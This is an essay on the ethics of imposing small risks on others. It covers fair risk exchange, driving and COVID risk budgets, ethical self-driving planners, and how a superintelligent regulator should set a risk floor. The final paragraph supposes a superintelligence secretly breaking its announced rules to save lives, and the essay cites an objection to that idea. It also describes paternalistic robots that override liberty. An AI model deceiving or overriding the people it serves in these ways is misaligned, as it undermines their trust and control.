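Hansson uses the idea of exchange to decide when people may impose risks on each other. He starts from a right not to be exposed to risk through other people's actions, and asks when something else overrides it. *Seven Myths of Risk* (Hansson, 2000) gives one reason for starting from this right. Mainstream economists do not weigh one person's gain against another's loss, so they will not endorse taking money from a rich person to help a poor one without the rich person's consent. Risk analysts do weigh them, so they would let a rich person endanger a poor one against her will if he profited enough.

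In his later essay, Hansson reaches his principle by correcting a series of simpler rules:

| Nobody should be exposed to a risk unless... | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| it brings a greater benefit to somebody | A factory may endanger its neighbours for other people's profit |
| it brings a greater benefit to her | Strangers' driving is no use to her, so she could stop nearly all traffic |
| it brings her a greater benefit, or several people bear the same risk in a system that benefits her | People may exchange only risks of the same kind |
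| it is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage | One class may bear most of the danger for a tiny gain |
| it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage | This is Hansson's proposal, which he calls preliminary |

An example with two factories shows why he allows people to exchange risks of different kinds. One factory, near your home, emits a slightly dangerous chemical while making a product you never use. Another, far away, also pollutes, but it makes a product you do use, and one of its neighbours uses the product made near you. Neither of you benefits from the factory whose pollution you breathe, but you both benefit from the arrangement as a whole.

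The requirement of fairness addresses societies in which a lower class does all the dangerous work and an upper class lives in comfort. Such a system works to everyone's advantage if the lower class is even slightly better off than it would be outside society. Hansson thinks members of the lower class could still demand a fair share of the benefits.

This is more promising for everyday risks than Fletcher's test, because it covers a neighbour who owns no toaster but sometimes lights candles. It is also easy to abuse. Suppose ordinary household life is worth $10,000 a year to her and exposes her to $20 of risk. Another resident then starts juggling torches, which adds $5 of risk and gives her no benefit. If the regulator assesses household life as a whole, it would allow the juggling because she still benefits greatly overall. If it tests each act separately, she can veto the juggling, but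 she can also veto a stranger's drive to work. The regulator would have to test kinds of conduct, such as driving or cooking, and somebody would have to decide how finely to divide them.

Respecting individuals can also lead to more deaths. In another of Hansson's examples, a chemical plant has a gas leak. The only available repairman could fix it but would have a 90 percent chance of dying in an explosion. The alternative is to release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 people nearby a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Hansson thinks a rational decision-maker could refuse to send the repairman, even though releasing the gas would kill about ten people. The refusal is easier to defend as a limit on what anyone may demand of one man than as a fair exchange, since the ten who die would get very little in return.

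### The risk from one driver

Driving is the standard example of a mutual risk. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) report *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026) put US road deaths in 2025 at 36,640, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles driven. Deaths were still falling in early 2026, when 7,770 people died between January and March, 4.3 percent fewer than a year before, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate*.

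At the 2025 death rate, driving 10,000 miles causes an average of 110 millionths of a death. The risk to others is lower, because this figure includes drivers who kill only themselves. If half of those killed were outside the responsible driver's car (a guess), someone who drives 10,000 miles a year imposes a yearly risk of about 55 in a million, or 1 in 18,000, on everyone else. Each mile is then as dangerous to others as five or six rounds of toast. Over sixty years, the driver's chance of killing somebody else is about 1 in 300.

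The rate also implies that Americans drove about 3.3 trillion miles, or 9,800 for each of 340 million people. Dividing half of the deaths among everyone gives each person a yearly risk of about 54 in a million from other people's driving. A person who drives 10,000 miles therefore imposes almost exactly the risk that the average person bears, which is what the driver's reply requires.

The exchange is much less even for other people. The table assumes that a cyclist poses a hundredth of a driver's danger to others and faces twice the average danger from traffic. It also assumes that a truck is no more dangerous per mile than a car, which probably understates the danger from trucks.

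| Person | Yearly risk of death imposed on others | Yearly risk borne from other people's driving |
|---|---|---|
| Driver, 10,000 miles | 55 in 1 million | 54 in 1 million |
| Cyclist who never drives | 0.55 in 1 million | 108 in 1 million |
| Person who neither drives nor cycles | 0 | 54 in 1 million |
| Truck driver, 100,000 miles | 550 in 1 million | 54 in 1 million |

The cyclist bears nearly 200 times as much risk as she imposes. On Fletcher's test, any driver who injures her should compensate her, however carefully he drove. The truck driver imposes ten times as much risk as he bears, and his real position is probably even more favourable because his heavy cab protects him in a crash.

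Hansson's principle leads to different conclusions. The person who neither drives nor cycles still eats food that trucks deliver and may one day need an ambulance. Most of the benefit of the truck's 100,000 miles goes to people other than the driver, so the truck may be easier to justify than an ordinary driver's Sunday outing, even though the outing fits the pattern of matching risks much better. The cyclist gains from deliveries too, but it is less clear that she gets a fair share, because she might gain almost as much from a system with lower speed limits and separate cycle lanes.

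The exchange breaks down most completely for exhaust. On Bressler's central estimate for the hotter future, expected deaths from an average car's carbon dioxide are more than fifteen times our figure for crashes. Many of the victims will live near the end of the century, and they can't impose any risk on today's drivers in return.

A fair system also needs some standard of care. Keating (2018), in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, distinguishes three that American law uses. Under the strictest, people must reduce a risk until it is no longer significant. Under the feasibility standard, they must reduce significant risks as far as they can without destroying the activity. The cost-benefit standard requires only precautions that are worth their cost. Suppose a device that costs $50 a year would make a car a tenth less dangerous to others, and that this would prevent $33 of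 expected harm a year, at $6 million per death. The cost-benefit standard would not require the device. The feasibility standard might, since few people would give up driving to avoid paying $50 a year.

Keating defends the stricter standards because accidents devastate some people while others profit from the risk. That is a good reason to demand more than $33 worth of care toward the cyclist. It is a weaker reason for two drivers who put each other at risk, because each would pay $50 for protection worth $33.

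### Control instead of exchange

Steigleder also thinks that rights must permit driving, but he does not think reciprocity can explain why. Pedestrians and cyclists do not impose the same risks on drivers that drivers impose on them, and if one counts all the different risks people impose on each other, it is hard to tell whether the totals match.

He proposes two principles instead. Everyone has a right not to bear risks of significant harm without sufficient reason, and everyone has a right, within limits, to do things that put others at risk. To reconcile these rights, he divides risks into two kinds. A risk is an *F-risk*, for freedom, if a general ban on it would excessively restrict the rights of the people who impose it. All other risks are *W-risks*, for well-being, and people may not impose them without a special justification, such as the informed consent of those exposed.

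Some F-risks qualify because the possible harm is moderate or the damaged object can be replaced. Steigleder's example is a woman who drinks coffee while reading a borrowed book. If she is careful and could afford a new copy, she may take the risk, but not if the book is a first edition that the author signed for the owner's grandfather. He also thinks someone with a bad cold need not isolate herself completely, because a few days of illness for someone else is a relatively moderate harm compared with the burden of isolation. She should still keep her distance and avoid people who are especially vulnerable.

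Other F-risks could kill, but the person who imposes them can control them well enough to be confident that they won't. Steigleder's examples are careful driving and the proper use of a gas stove. If the driver stops paying attention, the same journey creates a W-risk and becomes impermissible.

This protects the cyclist better than reciprocity does, because what the driver owes her no longer depends on whether she drives. It also gives a regulator something to look for. But control is never complete, since tyres burst and drivers have heart attacks. If careful drivers caused only a tenth of the deaths outside their own cars, they would still kill about 1,800 Americans a year, although each could be confident of killing nobody. Steigleder treats cumulative risks separately, alongside the duties of the state. Careful driving also does not control exhaust fumes, so the fumes from a careful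 journey would seem to be a W-risk even if the danger of a crash is not.

### Adler's objection to risk pools

Adler asks whether matching risks could justify a de minimis threshold. In the argument he considers, anyone who risks killing others must compensate them beforehand, because nobody can compensate a dead person. A group of people might do this by forming a *risk pool*, in which they all accept the same risk, *r*\*, from one another. Acts that impose no more than *r*\* could then be permissible, while riskier acts would not be. If the argument worked, *r*\* would be a threshold that came from social practice and had a moral basis.

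Adler replies that the benefit a member of the pool gets from the practice compensates her, and that the risk to everyone else does not. He supports this with two cases, which we can put into numbers by imagining a village where everyone lets off fireworks.

| | Risk to the villager | Cost of that risk at $6 million per death | Benefit to her | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone bears the same risk but gains little | 1 in 100,000 | $60 | $10 | Loses $50 |
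| She bears twice the usual risk but gains a lot | 2 in 100,000 | $120 | $200 | Gains $80 |

In the first village, the inhabitants impose equal risks on each other, and all of them would be better off without fireworks. In the second, one woman bears a risk greater than *r*\*, but she has no obvious reason to complain about not being compensated. A threshold at *r*\* would forbid the fireworks that benefit her while permitting those that make everyone in the first village worse off.

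Adler seems right about this, and real risks can follow the first pattern. A heavy car protects the people inside it but does more harm to the people it hits. If all drivers buy heavier cars because others have, their risks stay equal, but the roads may become more dangerous for everyone.

Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, reaches a related conclusion about accident law. He finds no compelling moral basis for Fletcher's test in fairness, standing or causation. He argues that two other considerations override the test: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the risky activity.

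Reciprocity still matters, but less. Someone who makes toast every morning can't consistently demand that her neighbour stop, unless his toaster is more dangerous than hers. Her habit is also some evidence that she thinks toast is worth the risk, though such evidence is weaker when people have little choice, as when they drive because there is no bus. So a regulator has some reason to leave a risk alone if people impose it on each other. If only one side imposes the risk, the regulator should check what benefit, if any, the people exposed to it get. But the regulator still has to compare benefits with risks to know whether an exchange is worth having.

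### Risk and power

The philosophers Kritika Maheshwari and Sven Nyholm raise a different worry, that even a risk small enough to tolerate can put one person in another's power. They draw on an old idea in political philosophy that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere with her whenever he likes, even if he never does, as with a slave whose master is kind.

Suppose a man owns a dam above a single cottage. The dam has a one-in-a-million chance of bursting each year, and the cottage's tenant accepts this risk in return for cheap electricity. But he can raise the water whenever he wants, nobody inspects the dam, and she can't afford to move. Even if he never raises it, she would be wise to stay on good terms with him. A person living below a properly inspected public reservoir would not need to do this, even if the chance of a flood were the same.

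Steigleder sees a milder form of this inequality in nearly every imposed risk, because the person who acts can decide whether to act, while the person exposed has to live with that decision. Steigleder therefore puts the burden of justification on the person who acts. Reciprocity would reduce the inequality in the dam case. If the tenant owned another dam above the owner's house, the owner could not bully her so easily, although both would be in more danger.

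Taken too far, the worry would bring back the paralysis problem, because anyone with a toaster has slight power over their neighbours. It is most convincing when one person can increase the risk at will and nobody can stop them. Licences, speed limits and courts prevent drivers from having that kind of power over cyclists, at least when the authorities enforce the rules. A floor based only on the size of the risk would treat the private dam and the public reservoir alike, and so would not account for what is wrong with the private dam.

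### Personal risk budgets

During the COVID-19 pandemic, some people exchanged risks by explicit agreement. Six people who shared a house in San Francisco wanted to know how much risk each was bringing home, so they built a calculator to measure it. Their microCOVID Project measured risk in microCOVIDs, each a one-in-a-million chance of catching the disease. In IEEE Spectrum's *These Technologists Are Trying to Make COVID-19 Risk Assessment*, one of the housemates said that users could budget risk much as they would dollars.

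The calculator estimated the risk of an activity by multiplying the chance that the other person had COVID by the chance that the activity would transmit it if they did. In an example from the microCOVID Project's *Computing microCOVIDs*, a companion has a 1 percent chance of being infected, and watching a film indoors with an infected companion has an 8 percent chance of transmitting the virus. The risk from watching the film is therefore 0.01 × 0.08, or 800 microCOVIDs.

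Users then added up their activities. The microCOVID Project's *White Paper* gives a made-up week with two grocery trips at 25 microCOVIDs each and two masked outdoor walks at 1 each, totalling 52. The microCOVID Project's *Q&A* suggested a budget of 10,000 a year, or 192 a week, for healthy people without vulnerable close contacts. That budget amounts to a 1 percent chance of infection a year, and a single indoor film would use up four weeks' worth. The suggested budget was 1,000 a year for people who were more vulnerable or had more vulnerable close contacts.

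The founders' own house was stricter. Their launch post, *microCOVID.org*, describes an agreement that allowed each person 3,000 microCOVIDs a year from activities outside the house, about 58 a week, and mentions another house that kept to four a week. Suppose each of the six housemates used the full 3,000, and anyone who caught COVID had a 30 percent chance of giving it to each of the others. Each person would then bear 3,000 microCOVIDs from her own activities and another 4,500 from the other five. She would accept the 4,500 because she wanted the freedom to use her own 3,000, and the housemates had agreed to pool their risks on these terms.

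A budget also settles whether to count risks by the act or by the year. A grocery trip at 25 microCOVIDs looks negligible, but nobody has to decide whether it is, because its risk is added to the total. People can use their allowance for the activities they value most, which they could not do under a limit on each activity.

Adding up the chances of infection works well only when they are small. A hundred activities at 20,000 microCOVIDs each would add up to a 200 percent chance of infection, but if the risks were independent, the true figure would be about 87 percent. The estimates also depend on current infection rates, and the microCOVID Project now asks users to look these up themselves because its data source has stopped providing them.

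A microCOVID measures the user's own chance of getting ill, which is its main limitation as a measure of harm to others. Converting it into a risk to other people requires further assumptions. If each infected person passed the virus to one other person, and one in 200 of those people died, the standard budget would allow 50 millionths of an expected death a year among others, close to our figure for a driver. If the other person was frail and had a 1 in 10 chance of dying once infected, the same budget would allow 1,000 millionths. The project's stricter budget would reduce that to 100 millionths, still twice the risk that a healthy user on the standard budget imposes on healthy friends.

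## What measuring and summing every risk would change

The San Francisco housemates could budget their risks because they had a calculator to do the arithmetic. A superintelligence might add up the risks from fires, crashes, fumes and infections across a whole city in a similar way. Several arguments about small risks depend on nobody being able to do this now. Few philosophers have asked what would follow if somebody could, so the inferences about superhuman measurement are ours unless we attribute them to a source.

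Adler imagines an ideal official who can calculate without effort but still lacks information, such as whether a neighbour's wiring is frayed. Effortless calculation and better information would affect different arguments.

### When calculation is cheap

The defence of thresholds as a way to save effort depends on how much that effort is worth. If a person's time is worth $30 an hour, a minute's thought is worth 50 cents. At $6 million per death, a 1 in 12 million risk of killing someone also comes to 50 cents. So it would not be worth her spending a minute on any smaller risk, even if she could always remove it. Smith's figure for the risk from a round of toast is about 80 times smaller than 1 in 12 million.

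If a superintelligence could consider a risk for a millionth of a cent, the same reasoning would let it ignore only risks below about 1.7 in a million billion. This threshold is 50 million times lower than the human one, but still not zero. Adler assumes that current computers could not store complete histories of the universe either, or could do so only at huge expense. A superintelligence would presumably also need simplified models, but they would not have to omit risks like toaster fires.

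If risks were easy to calculate, it would also be easier to judge a pesticide for the whole country instead of town by town. Lundgren and Stefánsson doubted that anyone without perfect foresight could do this properly. But a regulator could avoid much of the forecasting by adding each new pesticide's expected deaths to those from everything she had already approved, and tightening the rules as the total grew. This would favour the earliest applicants unless she could withdraw old approvals. A regulator who could do all this would have little need for a threshold, though, because she could compare each pesticide's benefits with the deaths it adds.

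Better measurement would affect the other arguments unevenly.

| Argument | Effect of much better measurement |
|---|---|
| A risk is negligible if nobody could ever detect the harm | Fewer risks would be negligible, because investigators could trace more deaths |
| Enough good can justify infringing a right against risk | A regulator could compare the good with the risk for each act, but would still have to choose the margin |
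| People owe compensation only if harm follows | More victims of fumes and infections could find out whom to claim from |
| People have a right only against harms that would need little explanation | More acts would infringe the right, because sensors would reveal faults in advance |
| Each contribution to a shared harm may be the one that triggers it | Most contributors could learn that theirs does not |
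| People may impose risks like those they accept | A regulator could check whether the risks match, but not whether the exchange is fair |
| Roulette is worse than an equally risky breakfast | None |

The fourth row concerns Smith's theory, in which abnormality depends on the evidence. If a toaster with a frayed wire starts a fire, people will ask what went wrong. If a sensor had already reported the fray, the fire would need much less explanation. Installing the sensor could therefore mean that using the toaster, which was permissible before, infringes the neighbour's rights, although the toaster is no more dangerous. This may be reasonable, since the owner now knows about the fault and can fix it.

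### Identifying the people at risk

Better information can turn a small risk to many people into a large risk to a few. Suppose a food preservative will kill ten people in a country of ten million, all of them among the 100 who carry a rare gene.

| What the regulator knows | People at risk | Each person's risk | Expected deaths | Strongest ex ante complaint, at $6 million per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
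| Only the average | 10,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | $6 |
| Who carries the gene | 100 | 1 in 10 | 10 | $600,000 |
| Who will die | 10 | Certain | 10 | $6 million |

If the preservative is worth $7 to each person, the regulator can tell everyone that it is a good bet for them. Once she has a list of the carriers, she can no longer tell them that. As tests became cheaper, Frick's excuse for not identifying the victims would cover fewer cases, and ex ante contractualism would forbid some things it now permits.

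Adler describes a chemical that harms people with a rare mutation. In a footnote, he assumes that the probabilities do not reflect the beliefs of an omniscient observer, who would know who had the mutation. For readers who object, he suggests instead a chemical that causes the mutation in a few people by an indeterministic process.

The list would matter less on other views. Expected deaths are ten with or without it, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve would already have officials decide as they would with full information. But the list would give the regulator a new option. If she could supply the 100 carriers with safe food for $1,000 each, she could spend $100,000 and keep a preservative worth $70 million.

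Perfect prediction would solve the paralysis problem for acts that kill on their own. Of the 3.65 billion risky acts in the city each year, only three or four kill anybody. A regulator who could identify those acts in advance could stop them and leave everyone else alone.

Good but imperfect prediction might come close. Suppose an alarm detects 99 percent of the acts that are about to kill someone, but also goes off for one harmless act in a million. In a year there would be about 3,650 false alarms and 3.6 real ones, so each alarm would mean roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of a death. At $6 million per death, the expected cost of ignoring an alarm would be about $6,000, which is more than enough to justify the interruption. The average resident would be interrupted about once every 270 years.

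If the alarm instead went off for one harmless act in a thousand, each resident would be interrupted three or four times a year, and each interruption would remove a risk worth only $6 on average. Whether the power to prevent harm is tolerable therefore depends heavily on the rate of false alarms.

### The chance that an estimate is wrong

A superintelligence could also be wrong about the risks it measures. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability is only the probability of harm if the argument behind it is sound. To find the overall probability, one must add the chance of harm if the argument is flawed:

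P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Here *X* is the harm and *A* means that the argument is sound. Suppose a superintelligence calculates that an act has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone. There is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the calculation is wrong, in which case the risk is 1 in 1,000. Then

P(*X*) = (1/1,000,000,000 × 9,999/10,000) + (1/1,000 × 1/10,000) ≈ 1/10,000,000

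The second term alone comes to one in ten million, a hundred times the calculated risk. The overall risk can't be lower than this, even if the calculated figure is one in a trillion. To reduce the second term to one in a billion, the chance of a mistake would have to fall to one in a million.

To show how often people make mistakes, Ord and colleagues cite hospital studies which suggest that staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1 or 2 percent of the time. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of statistical results contained errors. Ord and colleagues think a mistake rate of 1 in 1,000 for each simple calculation is not unreasonable. It is usually harder to estimate how large the risk would be if the argument were flawed.

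Experts can also misread a correct number. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, describes physicists who calculated that ten years of experiments at a particle collider had less than a 1 in 50 million chance of quickly destroying the Earth. They concluded that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. That is 50 million decades, so their limit allowed for a high probability that the collider would destroy the Earth at some point during that time. Kent also warns against treating an upper limit on a risk as an estimate of it. The survival of the Moon, for example, can show that a risk is below some level, but not how far below.

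A superintelligence would presumably make few arithmetical mistakes, but Ord and colleagues distinguish these from errors in the model and in the underlying theory. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. Faster calculation would not have corrected his estimate, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heated the Earth.

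Independent checks can help a great deal. If a second calculation also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, both would be wrong once in 100 million cases. The second term would then fall to 1 in 100 billion. But a superintelligence that checked its own work, or had a copy of itself check it, might repeat the same mistake.

Accident records provide another check on calculations for familiar acts. The city's residents perform ten million risky acts a day. If one calculation covered them all and the true risk were 1 in 1,000, about 10,000 people would die on the first day, and everyone would know the calculation was wrong. If each act had its own calculation, about 1,000 of the day's calculations would be wrong and one person would die, which would come to 365 deaths a year instead of 3.65. Officials would notice 365 deaths from fires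 but could easily miss the same number from fumes.

Ord and colleagues say that an extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire does not warrant this kind of analysis, because the stakes are too low. That is sensible for one household, but a regulator who applies the same estimate to billions of acts has much more reason to check it. The formula matters most for new products and activities, which have no accident records.

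Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning would not forbid everything, even though any act could be dangerous in some way nobody has thought of. If an act such as dropping a pencil has no plausible way of causing a disaster, not acting seems just as likely to cause one. One could give much the same answer in the case of the shopper and the envoy.

### AI forecasters

AI systems have recently become about as good as the best people at forecasting ordinary events. The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported in February that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its ForecastBench test. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to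 Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, explains that "parity" between AI and human forecasters means the difference was not statistically significant. The forecaster compares tournaments to exhibition matches and says they don't prove that AI is generally as good as people. AI's main advantage is speed, since in half an hour it can do research that would take this forecaster a week. Developers can also test a program on questions whose answers they already know, showing it only the information available on some past date.

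Governments and insurers might well use such systems to assess risks. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic, another forecasting company, has worked for the British government. But success at predicting elections is weak evidence that a system can recognize a one-in-a-billion risk. To be 95 percent confident that an act kills someone less than once in a billion times, one would need to observe about three billion cases without a death, which is most of a year's worth of risky acts by the whole city.

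A regulator also has to predict what would happen if she intervened. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a test that the Forecasting Research Institute ran about a year earlier. In that test, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Experts at the institute believed that AI was still worse than the best people at these questions, and they were preparing a better test.

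Even a correct conditional forecast may not show what causes what. Households with smoke alarms might have fewer fatal fires partly because careful people buy alarms. If so, forcing everyone else to buy one would save fewer lives than the comparison suggests.

### Chaos and people's reactions

Some events may be impossible to predict far in advance, however good the forecaster is. In a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny differences in starting conditions grow into large ones. If an error doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately adds only about ten days of useful prediction.

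Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* considers whether the best human forecasters are already close to such a limit. A 2010 study by Daniel Reeves and others found that prediction markets for sports and films did only 3 to 6 percent better than simple statistical models. But the post argues that leagues deliberately keep sports unpredictable, for instance by capping salaries, and that even a small improvement can be large compared with what other information adds. It puts the chance that AI will forecast far better than the best people at about 70 percent.

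Chaos makes it harder to predict individual victims than totals. A superintelligence might know that the city's exhaust will kill about four people next year without being able to tell who they are. Each resident would then still face only a small risk, and ex ante contractualists could still give their usual justification. But on Steuwer's view, a victim may be doomed even if nobody could ever identify her, because a chaotic process can be fully deterministic.

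People may also change their behaviour in response to a rule. The judges in the Orange No. 17 case saw that a ban might lead manufacturers to use a more dangerous dye. If a superintelligence stopped everyone with a cold from driving, some would take the bus and infect other passengers. The superintelligence would have to predict how people would respond to each possible rule, and people might respond to its predictions too.

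### Cars that distribute risk

Self-driving cars provide a small example of machines that measure the risks they impose on strangers. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, designed a planner that repeatedly works through four steps:

1. It generates many possible paths for the car and estimates the risk that each path poses to every road user.
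2. It sorts the paths by validity, partly according to whether they exceed a maximum acceptable risk.
3. It calculates a cost for each path in the best available group, based on risk, comfort and progress.
4. It takes the path with the lowest cost, then starts again.

The planner measures risk as expected harm and rates the harm of a collision from 0 to 1. The harm depends partly on how much the collision would change each person's speed. If a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour hits a stationary cyclist who weighs 100 kilograms with her bicycle, the formula gives a change of about 47 kilometres an hour for her and 3 for the car. The model also treats people not enclosed in a vehicle separately, but it ignores age and gender.

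The maximum acceptable risk works like a threshold for each manoeuvre. If passing a cyclist would exceed the limit, the car must stay behind her, but it may exceed the limit when it has no other option. A car that accepted no risk could not move, which roboticists call the "freezing robot problem". Geisslinger and colleagues don't give a number for the limit and think society should choose it. Any number would raise the problem of the thousand towns, because cars overtake cyclists so many times.

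Four principles determine the cost of risk:

| Principle | How it affects the cost of a path |
|---|---|
| Overall risk | Adds the average risk to all road users |
| Equality | Adds the average difference between any two people's risks |
| Priority for the worst-off | Adds a cost for the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however improbable |
| Responsibility | Gives less weight to the risks of people who create danger, for example by breaking traffic rules |

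Geisslinger and colleagues gave the principles equal weight in their tests, which can have odd results. Suppose one path gives three people a risk of 5 in a million each, while another reduces the risk to 1 in a million for two of them and leaves the third at 5. The average risk falls from 5 to 2.33, but the average difference between people's risks rises from 0 to 2.67, so the two terms still add up to 5. If everything else were the same, the planner would score the paths equally, even though the second makes two people safer without increasing anyone's risk.

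Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios against a selfish planner, which minimized only the car's own risk, and a standard one that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the ethical planner exposed its own car to about as much risk as the selfish planner did, but exposed pedestrians and cyclists to much less. The advantage was less clear in the simulated accidents, where the ethical and selfish planners caused similar harm to some of the people outside the car. They attribute this partly to the small number of accidents.

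The other road users in these simulations did not react to the car, so the test left out the principle of responsibility. In real traffic, pedestrians might learn that self-driving cars always stop and begin stepping in front of them. Geisslinger and colleagues hope to discourage this by giving less weight to such pedestrians' risks. The policy would deter people only if they knew about it, and some who step into the road are careless, frightened or running from someone. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that a car can't know all of this.

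In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) criticize this planner for estimating every risk from the car's point of view. When a car overtakes through another driver's blind spot, that driver doesn't know exactly where it is going, even if its path is precisely planned. Their own planner estimates how uncertain other people are about the car's movements, then averages the risks estimated from their points of view with those estimated from the car's.

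In 683 simulated scenarios, this planner exposed its own car to 7.5 to 8.7 percent more risk than a selfish planner did, and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 percent. A planner that considered only other people's risks did worst overall because it put its own car in much more danger. The researchers chose the levels of uncertainty by hand, and the other vehicles again did not react. A driver's uncertainty raises her measured risk, so part of the reduction may reflect fewer surprises rather than fewer injuries.

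Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, trained a program by trial and error on recordings of real traffic, with a penalty for the risk it posed to all road users. In the method they built on, the program drives as well as it can while keeping the expected total penalty below a limit. This is closer to the housemates' budgets than to a threshold for each manoeuvre. Because dangerous moments are rare, they trained the program on them more often than they occurred in the recordings. It reduced risk more than the programs they compared it with, while still driving well. But its predictions of where pedestrians and cyclists would go were based on the paths they went on to take in the recordings, with some random error added, and a real car would not have that information.

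### Surveillance

A regulator can learn how many people toasters kill from accident records alone, but to learn how dangerous one person's toaster is this morning, she may have to know the state of the wiring, what is lying beside the toaster, and whether the neighbour is asleep. The alarm that could prevent nearly all the city's 3.65 deaths would have to monitor all 3.65 billion acts, many of them inside people's homes.

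At $6 million per death, monitoring that prevented all the deaths would be worth about $22 million a year, or $22 per resident. If the average resident would pay more than $22 a year to keep sensors out of her kitchen, the monitoring would do more harm than good, even if the equipment and calculations were free. The case for monitoring roads is stronger because people have less privacy there and other people's driving gives the average American a risk of death of about 54 in a million a year, which amounts to $324 a year at the same value per death.

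Measuring every risk would also create a problem of power that price alone does not capture. Whoever held the records would know every household's habits and could use that knowledge to threaten or embarrass people, much as the dam owner could intimidate his tenant by raising the water. Some measurements avoid this problem. A toaster that switches itself off when it detects smoke can prevent a fire without sending information to anyone.

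## Rules for setting the floor

A superintelligence that could estimate the risk of every act, even eating breakfast, would not need a floor to save itself work. It might still need one for the sake of the people it governs, because being watched and corrected would burden them however easy the calculations were.

### Reasons that do not depend on ignorance

Suppose every resident of the city had to ask permission for each of her ten risky acts a day, and the superintelligence always granted it within a second. She would lose at most ten seconds a day, but she would have to disclose all her plans, and she could do nothing, however small, without permission from a machine that might refuse next time. A floor would let her do a range of things without explaining them to anyone.

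*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), an early proposal for what a superintelligence should aim at, illustrates the danger with the science fiction story *With Folded Hands*. The robots in the story protect people from death, pain and distress but care nothing for their liberty. Yudkowsky thinks careless designers are much more likely to get everyone killed than to produce this world, but he still counts it as a future in which humanity has lost.

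Constant correction also takes people's time. A superintelligence can save a cook the minute of thought needed to realize that her curtain is too near the toaster, but she still needs a minute to move the curtain. That minute, like a minute of thought, is wasted unless it removes a risk of at least 1 in 12 million.

Restrictions create risks too. On our earlier estimates, cooking on a stove is nearly four times as dangerous to other people as using a toaster. If the superintelligence banned toasters and just over a quarter of toaster users switched to the stove, more neighbours would die than before. Telling someone to replace an old toaster could also backfire, because driving ten miles to the shop and back imposes as much risk on strangers as making 55 rounds of toast. A superintelligence could foresee such effects but often couldn't avoid them, so it should leave a risk alone if correcting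 it would be more dangerous.

Finally, people need to know in advance what they are free to do. *Free to Optimize*, a later essay by Yudkowsky, discusses why courts follow precedent even though later judges may know more than earlier ones. The usual rationale is that people can make contracts and plans only if they can predict how the law will treat them. He concludes that the law exists to give people a predictable environment in which they can improve their own futures, not to make the world perfect. A reader commented that judges who know their decision will bind later courts have an incentive to look for a good rule instead of favouring the more sympathetic party.

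A number alone would not provide this predictability, because hardly anyone knows whether their toaster's risk is above or below one in a million. The superintelligence would have to translate the floor into terms people can use, such as "any toaster with sound wiring".

### Weighing every case

One could object that the superintelligence could simply add the cook's minute, her annoyance and the danger of the trip to the shop to its calculation, and intervene whenever the benefit of removing the risk outweighed them all. It would sometimes remove a one-in-a-billion risk because doing so burdened no one, and sometimes leave a one-in-a-million risk because removing it would ruin a wedding. This procedure has no floor, and Adler's ideal official would follow it.

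The objection holds for lost time and side effects. These vary with each intervention, so a floor based on them would only be a rough average of many separate answers. The objection is less convincing for predictability and permission, which depend on the policy as a whole. A resident who knows that the superintelligence will interfere whenever it calculates that interfering is better on balance can't be sure of being left alone, even if it never interferes with her. A calculation for one case will leave out this harm, because a single further intervention adds almost nothing to the insecurity the policy has already caused.

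The superintelligence should therefore compare whole policies as well as single acts. Leaving all the city's ordinary acts alone costs at most about $22 per resident a year, or six cents a day. If the average resident values the assurance of being left alone at more than that, a policy with a floor does more good than one that weighs every case. This is still a cost-benefit argument, applied to rules. It is compatible with most of what Adler says, because he leaves open what follows when people choose general rules.

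Adler also describes a procedure that could serve as a floor. If two options differ by less than some small amount in the risk they pose to any one person, the official picks the less intrusive option, and doing nothing counts as less intrusive than issuing an order. The official calculates the full costs and benefits only when the difference is larger. Adler offers this as a way to save effort, but it would protect people's freedom even if calculation took no effort.

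The superintelligence might be tempted to announce a floor and secretly break it whenever that would save a life with little downside. *Free to Optimize* considers a similar deception, in which a machine pretends that it will not help people but helps them anyway. Yudkowsky answers that people want to steer their own lives, not just believe that they do.

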